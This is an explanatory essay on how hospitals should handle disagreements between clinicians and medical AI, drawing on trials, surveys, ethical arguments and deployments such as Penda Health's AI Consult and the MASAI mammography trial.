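Another of the *Science* experiments tested an early version of o1 on five written cases about what to do next for a patient, and it scored 89%. Goh and colleagues (2025) had already used these cases in a randomised trial with 92 physicians (*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*). Physicians without AI had a median score of 34%, compared with 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92% but physicians who could use it scored only 76%, which suggests that they often kept their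 own answer when the AI had a better one.

This pattern may be general. A *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments which found that collaboration improved results where humans were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better. Nearly all of the *JAMA* article's medical evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

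#### A trial with a newer model

GPT-4 and o1 are out of date. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The updated paper includes a randomised trial from April 2026 with 101 generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automated grader scored the plans against these ratings.

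Physicians did better with access to AI, but still scored below leading AI systems working alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case when they used GPT-5.4, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone, which means the physicians and the AI made partly different errors.

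This result is encouraging, but it partly reflects the kind of disagreement involved. The two plans can be combined when one side recommends a blood test that the other forgot, but not when only one side wants to operate. The physicians were also generalists answering questions meant for specialists, so the result is weak evidence about disputes between an AI and a specialist.

The AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The grader often penalised a plan for implying a step without stating it, so these error rates may overstate the danger to a patient whose doctor would take the implied steps anyway.

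#### Estimating who wins from published figures

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is one older study with enough detail to estimate who was right when physicians and AI disagreed. It compared 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model. When a physician missed it, a model named it 31–51% of the time.

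For the strongest model, these figures imply that only the AI named the right diagnosis in about 25% of all cases, and only the physician did in about 10%. So when just one of them was right, it was the AI roughly 70% of the time. With the weakest model, it was the physician more than half the time. Both missed the diagnosis in about another quarter of cases. On a yes-or-no question, both can be wrong only if they give the same answer. Groups that mixed physicians and models did best overall, and adding one of the better models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

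#### What better models change

As an AI becomes more accurate, its judgment should prevail in more disagreements. If the accuracy of the AI in the worked example rose from 94% to 98% and it still disagreed with clinicians about 100 patients, it would be right in 90 of those cases. A clinician who saw disease where the AI didn't should then prevail only if missing a disease was more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The ten patients whom clinicians judged correctly would still matter, but a hospital would need many more cases to learn what they had in common.

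Newer models can also be harder to correct. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, had simulated clinicians argue with 21 versions of eight models about 61 published cases. GPT-4o almost always switched to the clinician's answer, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-5 with extended reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis only about 6–7% of the time, but when it was wrong, it accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement and GPT-5's persistence are therefore both weak evidence of who is right.

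### Why the right answer can be hard to establish

All these calculations assume that someone eventually learns who was right, but the decision itself often prevents that. When an endocrinologist overrides an AI's advice to biopsy a nodule, the override looks correct unless a cancer is found later. Counting only the biopsied nodules doesn't solve this, because clinicians choose to biopsy the ones that worry them.

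Hospitals can reduce the problem by following every disputed patient for a fixed period, whether the clinician or the AI prevailed. *AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had decided differently. This method can work if clinicians have treated similar patients in different ways and the records show why. It won't help much if the reason was something a clinician saw but didn't write down.

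Where no test can show who was right, the hospital has to rely on expert judges. In the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues, the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time. AI graders can also disagree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 17 percentage points. But a smaller model that the team trained on physicians' scores reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including the Brodeur study, so those findings probably don't depend on careless grading.

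The AI can also be better on average but worse for one group of patients. Suppose 20 of the 100 disputes in the first column concern patients with a rare condition, and the AI wins only 6 of those. Its overall share would still be 70% if it won 64 of the other 80. Always following the AI would then help most patients but harm this group. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, warns that overall gains can mask systematic harm to minorities, and that models trained on past records may do badly with unusual patients.

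Finding such groups takes a lot of data. If the AI was right in 70 of 100 disputes, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 60% to 78%. If it was right in 7 of 10, the interval is about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use for writing a rule.

Test cases can also be easier than real ones. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult published cases, which typically run to more than 1,000 words. Its list of ten diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, although its first choice was right in only 12%. The cases were published after the model's training data ended, so memory doesn't explain the result. The scoring may reward good guesses, and someone has already chosen which facts to put in the opening sentences. Real records are also full of details that shouldn't affect the advice, and Wu and colleagues found that every model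 did worse when they added or changed such details.

Obermeyer's point that the record leaves out much of what a clinician sees applies to these studies too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only studies make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf" and calls their conclusions scientifically invalid. Calling them invalid goes too far, because many real second opinions are also based on the record alone. But the missing information is a good reason not to assume that an AI that outperforms physicians in text-only studies will be right just as often when it disagrees with the doctor who examined the patient.

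### A silent trial before launch

A hospital can answer many of these questions for its own patients with a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the AI runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people providing care. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes one for a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. On earlier data the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it ranked a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one 90% of the time. In the silent trial the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

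Silent trials have no standard method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published examples and no formal guidelines. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was wrong with the patient. The international project CANAIRI is writing guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

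Until that guidance exists, the following protocol would measure disagreement properly. It builds on the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose.

1. Choose one decision, such as whether to biopsy a nodule, and define what counts as a disagreement. Fix the AI's version and settings. Agree how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, and what result would stop the launch, before anyone sees the data.

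2. Settle the permissions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that in the US an ethics board must determine whether the system is a medical device. It also calls for checks across patient groups and stress tests with bad inputs, such as scans that metal implants have distorted.

3. Run the AI when the clinician would normally decide, using only information available at that time. Keep the clinician's opinion out of the input. Lopez and colleagues found that models shared at least three diagnoses with an expert in 66% of runs when they worked alone and in 94% after seeing the expert's list. If the AI reads a note that already contains the doctor's diagnosis, the trial will overstate agreement.

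4. Have clinicians record their decision, their confidence and any important information that isn't in the record. Hide the AI's output from them to avoid automation bias.

5. Decide what happens if the AI appears to spot an emergency that everyone else missed. One option is for a clinician outside the treating team to check such alerts every day and step in if necessary. The trial should still count the original decisions.

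6. Ask at least two independent experts to judge every disagreement, without telling them which answer came from the AI. Let them say that both answers are acceptable or that nobody can tell. Follow the patients long enough for the disease to show itself.

7. Have the experts judge a random sample of agreements too, because the AI and the clinician can make the same mistake. In the first column of the worked example, they are both wrong about 30 of the 900 patients they agree on. A sample of 200 would turn up six or seven of those.

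8. Count the disputes that each side won, separately for each direction of disagreement and each important patient group, and weigh the errors by harm. If the AI does badly, find out why, fix it and repeat the trial on new patients.

Amoei and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 cases for serious harms that affect about 1% of patients, so that about ten such events can be expected. They also propose rejecting an AI if it and the clinicians are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In their example, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. The AI fails because both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice that rate.

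This test is probably too strict for most hospitals. Its proposers calculate that an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Some shared errors are also inevitable, because some cases are hard for both the clinician and the AI. In the same example, the AI is right and the clinician wrong in 80 cases, and the reverse is true in 60. A hospital with a good way of settling those 140 disputes could benefit a great deal from the AI, even though the two share more errors than chance would predict.

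A team in England's NHS used shadow mode to test an AI that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that staff later reviewed the hidden outputs and used them to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case. Because nobody acted on the outputs, the trial couldn't delay anyone's care.

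A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do once they see the AI's advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in only 35–47% of cases after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The hospital should therefore measure again after launch, when clinicians can see the advice, and run a new silent trial whenever the vendor changes the model. The contract should require the vendor to give the hospital enough notice to run that trial before it withdraws the old version.

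## The arguments over who should decide

A silent trial can show how often the AI is right when it and a clinician disagree, but who should have the final say also depends on who must answer for the result, what the patient wants and how much time there is. Ethicists have mostly defended one of three rules: the clinician should follow the AI, the clinician should be free to overrule it, or a second physician should decide. Pozzi and colleagues applied all three to one invented patient and concluded that none works as a general rule.

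### The lung-clot case

A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which makes bleeding more likely. But clots this small may not always need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

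The hospital has used an AI called PE-TER for more than five years. PE-TER is fictional, and its inventors stipulate that its treatment advice is about as good as a clinician's. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient looks stable to her and is afraid of anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

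### Deference

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI comes to surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with it. Such an obligation holds unless something weightier overrides it. A doctor's practical know-how might excuse a departure, but the doctor would have to show that it does. Bjerring and Busch don't welcome this result, because advanced AI is often a black box, meaning that nobody can follow how it reached its answer. A doctor who defers to it may therefore be unable to give the patient the reasons that patient-centred medicine requires.

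Grote and Berens (2020), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, make a more modest case. They imagine a dermatologist and an AI who disagree about a skin lesion and are about equally confident. The dermatologist is only one expert, and the AI has probably learned from the opinions of several, so deferring to the AI "would seem like a reasonable choice". They add that it is hard to know how much weight the AI deserves without knowing how it works.

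Deferring to the AI would mean giving the lung-clot patient the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that research often overstates AI's accuracy, and that deference leaves out what Dr Parker learns by examining the patient and listening to their fears. She would also have to answer for a treatment when she can't reconstruct the reasons for it.

These are good reasons not to follow PE-TER automatically, but they don't refute Bjerring and Busch, who say the obligation to follow an AI arises only when it is better than the doctor. PE-TER is only as good as the doctor. A harder test would be an AI that had been right in nine out of ten past disagreements. Dr Parker would then need a specific reason to think it was wrong about this patient, such as a history of bleeding that it had failed to take into account.

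### Overruling

Most official guidance, like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, gives clinicians the power to overrule AI. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of AI ethics, says that a human must make the final decision when it affects someone's life or quality of life and time permits. Some writers would let clinicians reject any output they can't verify. They reason that someone who must answer for a treatment shouldn't have to give it on grounds they can't check.

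Under this rule, Dr Parker can go ahead with monitoring. Pozzi and colleagues grant that the rule is quick, catches some AI errors and makes it clear who is responsible. But they object that the guidance has no criteria for when overruling is justified, so a doctor can reject good advice just because they dislike algorithms. To show the harm this can do, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, which seriously injured five people after someone overrode the ride's computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues know of little documentation of similar incidents with medical AI, and think the problem is under-researched.

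A doctor who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still check its track record, and philosophers such as Durán and Jongsma hold that evidence of reliability can justify believing an output. After five years PE-TER should have such a record, so its opacity alone would be a weak reason to reject its advice. Asking the AI for an explanation may not help much, because explanations can give users a false sense that the answer is justified.

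Pozzi and colleagues also say that overruling leaves no room for a compromise, such as a short course of anticoagulant. This criticism seems unfair, because Article 14 doesn't stop a doctor from taking part of the AI's advice. The bigger problem is that having the right to overrule the AI doesn't help Dr Parker decide whether to do so.

### A second opinion

In 2022, Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second opinion from another physician only when a diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge. They argue that two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, which a physician and an AI can't.

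In a reply the same year, Jongsma and Sand criticised this different treatment of agreement and disagreement. They argued that agreement needs justifying too, because a physician and an AI can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. In their later lung-clot paper with Pozzi, they added that demanding justification only for disagreements is unwarranted, because nobody knows in advance who is right.

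That goes too far. In the worked example from the previous section, a clinic that always followed the AI would be wrong on 30 of the 100 disputed patients and 30 of the 900 undisputed ones. A disputed case is therefore nine times as likely to involve a mistake as an undisputed one. As in a silent trial, it makes sense for a second physician to review every dispute and only a sample of the agreements.

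Under this rule, the lung-clot patient's treatment depends on the second physician. Pozzi and colleagues warn that the consultation could delay treatment, which has to be prompt to work. The second physician might also propose something else, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving three opinions instead of two.

Delay is less of a worry in this case than it looks, because the patient is stable and Dr Parker intends to watch and wait anyway, so there is probably time for a phone call. The possibility of a third opinion is more serious, and a hospital that adopts the rule has to say in advance who decides if the two physicians also disagree.

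### Treating the AI's advice as evidence

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules share the mistake of relying on an authority. They use the philosopher Keren's definition, in which an authority's word is a reason to disregard your other evidence. In their view, neither PE-TER nor Dr Parker should be treated as an authority in this sense. They consider PE-TER's advice one more piece of evidence, and think Dr Parker should work out what the disagreement is about before deciding how to handle it.

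The disagreement may be about the evidence. If PE-TER worked mainly from the scan, Dr Parker has information about the patient that it lacks, and more tests might resolve the disagreement. They may instead have the same facts but give the bleeding history different weight. Or they may differ over values. PE-TER's recommendation may be meant to prevent a dangerous clot and Dr Parker's to prevent a dangerous bleed, in which case both are cautious and the dispute is over which harm is more important to avoid.

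Dr Parker can then reconsider, order another test, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. In the paper's favoured example, she chooses a short course of anticoagulant. Pozzi and colleagues advise against using a standard protocol for all disagreements.

The paper seems to have drawn no published replies yet. Its proposed compromise, a short course of treatment, needs its own evidence, because lying between the other two options doesn't make it better. If the clot was harmless, the patient risks bleeding for no benefit, and if it was dangerous, the course may be too short.

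The proposal also leaves authority with the clinician. Dr Parker makes the decision in every version of the story, so in effect clinicians may overrule the AI but must reconsider first. That is a reasonable rule for a doctor at the bedside, but it doesn't help when no clinician sees the case, as when DERM clears a skin lesion. Hospitals also need a procedure for when a doctor reconsiders and still disagrees with the AI. The most useful part for a hospital is the sorting of disagreements by cause, and clinicians could record the cause each time they reject the AI's advice.

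### The argument against human review

Even under deference, a doctor receives the AI's advice and chooses to follow it. The August 2026 *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argues that for some work the doctor should not be there at all. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the argument:

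1. AI already outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose their skills.
3. When AI alone is better than humans alone, a human who checks its work makes the results worse.
4. Autonomous AI will therefore probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, and human review of it is likely to harm patients.

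The essay relies mainly on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier for its third step. It attributes the pattern partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, so both could profit if regulators accepted the argument. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The medical associations on the other side also have an interest, since they represent the clinicians whose authority is in question. These interests are a reason to examine the evidence closely, but they don't show which side is right.

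Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, but some comes from real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In a reply that appears in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study of 461 real visits in which physicians made worse recommendations than the AI even though they could see its advice. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, points out that it covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, and that the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, which would still have needed a doctor.

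The third step is also too weak to support the essay's conclusion. On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, letting clinicians override a more accurate AI helps only if more than half of their overrides are right, and often fewer than half are. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and were right in only 33 of those cases. Though bad at finding the right answer themselves, they were good at sensing when the AI might be wrong. The AI was right in 96% of the cases where they switched to its answer, and in at most 68% of those where they rejected it.

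This supports Emanuel's claim that doctors shouldn't overrule a better AI at will. It doesn't support removing doctors, because their objections identified the cases that most needed another look. If that pattern is common, Kempt and Nagel's rule is better than letting the clinician's objection prevail or ignoring it.

### The medical associations' case for physicians

The American Medical Association answered with a framework written with the Digital Medicine Society (Owens, 2026). According to the framework, AI will change individual tasks, but physicians' lasting responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology. Physicians must also balance competing risks and make decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals (quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). The American College of Physicians likewise holds that AI should complement, not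 replace, physicians' decision-making.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, also disputes the evidence. He says some of the studies the essay cites contradict its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED story.

Human connection is a good reason to keep doctors, but a weak reason to give them the final decision. Lantos, in *After the Aura*, describes a doctor who helps a frightened person make an uncertain decision. A doctor could do much of that while explaining an AI's diagnosis. Wachter, a physician, compares doctors to doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Both can be right, since a hospital can keep doctors for their other work and still limit when they override the AI.

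Clinical judgment justifies physicians' authority only where it improves decisions, which a hospital can measure. The associations' best argument is that it would be unfair to hold physicians responsible for a treatment they had no power to refuse. But this argument only requires that authority and responsibility stay together, so it would equally allow giving both to a hospital or an AI company.

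The dispute has since become political. In late September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) describes physicians' reaction. Even if Kennedy is right, that is a reason to consult the AI, and someone still has to decide what to do with its opinion.

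### What the patient can decide

A competent patient can refuse anticoagulants whatever Dr Parker and PE-TER recommend. It is less clear whether the patient should choose between their recommendations. Berz argues that it is unreasonable to make patients arbitrate between rival experts they can't assess, and that the clinician, who has a duty to act in the patient's interests, must remain in charge.

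This objection is sound when the dispute is about facts, but much weaker when it is about which harm is worse, because the patient knows that best. Disputes usually involve both questions, but some arithmetic can separate them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dr Parker believes a full dose would prevent two serious clots and cause three serious bleeds among 100 patients like this one. PE-TER's estimate for bleeds is the same, but it estimates that the dose would prevent six clots. By Dr Parker's estimates, treatment is worthwhile if a serious clot is more than 1.5 times as bad as a serious bleed. By PE-TER's, it is worthwhile if a clot is more than half as bad as a bleed.

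On either estimate, a patient who thinks a clot would be twice as bad as a bleed should take the drug, and one who thinks a bleed would be three times as bad as a clot should decline it. These patients can decide by their own values, without anyone establishing whether Dr Parker or PE-TER is right about the clots. The factual dispute matters only for patients who think a clot would be between 0.5 and 1.5 times as bad as a bleed, and a second physician would be most useful for them.

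Clinicians should therefore ask about the patient's priorities before disputing the AI's recommendation. They also shouldn't assume that the recommendation already reflects those priorities, because it can contain a view about acceptable risk that nobody chose. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models cases in which patients stated their preferences. The models differed in how aggressive their default recommendations were, and their advice moved in the direction the patient wanted between 62.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three chatbots' recommendations with those of specialist teams for brain aneurysms that had not burst. ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards intervention where the specialists had advised observation, although Gemini no longer did so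 when the case was written in the patient's voice.

Whether to tell patients about every disagreement is unsettled, and Pozzi and Jongsma leave the question open in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* says that patients should be able to get an explanation and contest a decision on request, but that there is no obligation to explain every time. A sensible minimum would be to tell patients whenever the disagreement could change their choice, and to answer questions about the rest.

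### What surveys can settle

Most people say the physician should prevail, though headline figures can overstate the majority. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 229 patients who were due for scans at a hospital in Cologne between February and May 2020. If a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 67% would follow the physician and 3% the AI. About a quarter were undecided, and the rest didn't answer. The abstract gives 96% for the physician because it counts only the patients who picked a side.

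McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, asked new students in Munich a similar question in October 2019, specifying that the AI was accurate and well tested. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail and 8.4% that the AI's should. Students rated each statement separately, and 30.5% of 823 agreed that the patient should choose.

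Most physicians surveyed at a large São Paulo hospital preferred something closer to Kempt and Nagel's rule. In August and September 2022, 108 of 159 wanted a third opinion when a physician and an AI disagreed (Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado, 2024, *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*). But only 2.4% of the 7,457 physicians invited responded, so the result may not represent even that hospital.

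All three surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Newer ones suggest that physicians' views on authority haven't softened much. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a Sermo survey in which 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight, though it doesn't give the sample size. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (2026), roughly 2,700 physicians chose between their own autonomy and an AI's clinical efficacy, and 66% valued their autonomy more. But when asked where prescribing AI should start, fewer than 2% answered "none", and 55% chose decisions about whether to extend a patient's current therapy. Physicians seem more open to AI when asked about a particular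 task.

Cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) most often said they would investigate further if an AI contradicted them, and many would seek a second opinion. This is close to what Pozzi and colleagues recommend. But in interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), cardiologists said they would rely on the AI if it confirmed what they already thought, and if doctors trust an AI only then, it can't correct many mistakes.

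A hospital can use surveys like these to learn which arrangements patients will accept and where its staff are likely to resist, but not to learn whose decisions leave patients better off. The patients in Cologne may have preferred the physician because they assumed the physician would be right more often, and they might answer differently if they knew that the AI had been right in 70 of the last 100 disputes. The Munich students did know that the AI was accurate and still chose the physician, so either they doubted it or they cared about something besides accuracy, such as having a person to hold responsible. A hospital should take that kind of concern seriously, but it should give less weight to physicians' preference for their own autonomy over better results, because their authority is supposed to benefit the patient.

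## Four ways of dividing authority that have been tested

Arguments and surveys don't settle which division of authority works best in practice, but researchers have tested at least four with real patients. At clinics in Kenya, an AI warns clinicians about possible mistakes, and the clinicians decide what to do. In European breast screening, radiologists decide cases that an AI has sorted or flagged. At a transplant hospital in China, an algorithm prescribed a drug, and physicians could veto the prescription. In American primary care, an AI screens people with diabetes for eye disease, and no clinician reads the photographs. A hospital copying any of these needs to know who acts first, who can stop whom, and what happens to the patient if nobody responds.

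### The AI warns and the clinician decides

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice and works without a doctor in the room. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, mistook a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. A yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

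*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a system in which the clinician acts first. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which was GPT-4o during the study. The reply takes less than three seconds on average and comes with a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, with or without changing the plan. Because the AI can only interrupt, the original plan goes ahead if the clinician clicks through a warning without reading it.

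Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians in early 2025, and Korom's team compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures warrant some caution because OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

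The warnings had much less effect during the settling-in month. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the team could count the red warnings they would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then coached its clinicians, chose a strong performer at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The clinicians had the final say throughout, so the improvement came from how Penda managed them and fixed the software, not from a change in authority.

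Penda was probably right not to let the AI block a plan outright. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment stayed red, compared with 34% of those that ended green, so a red warning was worth taking seriously. But if clinicians had been unable to proceed until the warning cleared, then in about a third of the visits where it stayed red, they would have had to rewrite a treatment plan that reviewers considered acceptable.

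Penda's reviewers thought two deaths during the study might have been preventable. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red warnings recommending oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when the pop-ups didn't appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings. The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software flagged the danger, but the clinician was in the comparison group and couldn't see the flags. The second death is a strong argument for having someone outside the treating team watch for emergencies during a silent trial.

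#### Whether patients did better

A later trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that AI Consult helps patients recover. It also makes a large benefit unlikely, because the most favourable estimate in the interval is about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

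Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI more highly than those of clinicians without it. Failures may be too rare in primary care for the effect of better plans to show within two weeks. The lack of coaching or incentives to use the tool may also have mattered. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. But in the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult spent about three minutes longer than the rest, apparently because they were responding to its warnings.

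The trial also gives unusually direct evidence about disagreement. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Even if every full acceptance and every outright refusal was unjustified, they would account for only 427 of those poor responses, so at least 289 were partial acceptances. Taking part of the AI's advice was therefore the most common mistake. This is a reason to be wary of compromises such as the short course of anticoagulant in the lung-clot case. A clinician who compromises with an AI may think they have settled the disagreement when they have left out the part of the advice that mattered.

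Clinicians also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those, more than half, some or all of the advice ended up in the clinician's final notes, even though the clinician was free to reject it. The reviewers found no patient harmed as a result, and in 118 visits the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's own notes.

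### A further reader settles the case

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, another reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. An AI can serve as a sorter, which determines how many radiologists read each mammogram, or as a reader, which can send a case to arbitration by flagging it as suspicious.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an AI mainly for sorting mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its latest results. The AI first gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that score 10 go to two radiologists and the rest go to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists can see the AI's findings as they read. The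 AI can neither recall a woman for tests nor give her the all-clear. If no radiologist responds, she waits longer for her result but doesn't get a wrong one.

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a normal result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. A difference of 11 could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than double reading, and it did.

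Radiologists with AI support also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That means each mammogram got about 1.1 readings on average instead of two. In the trial's interim analysis, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

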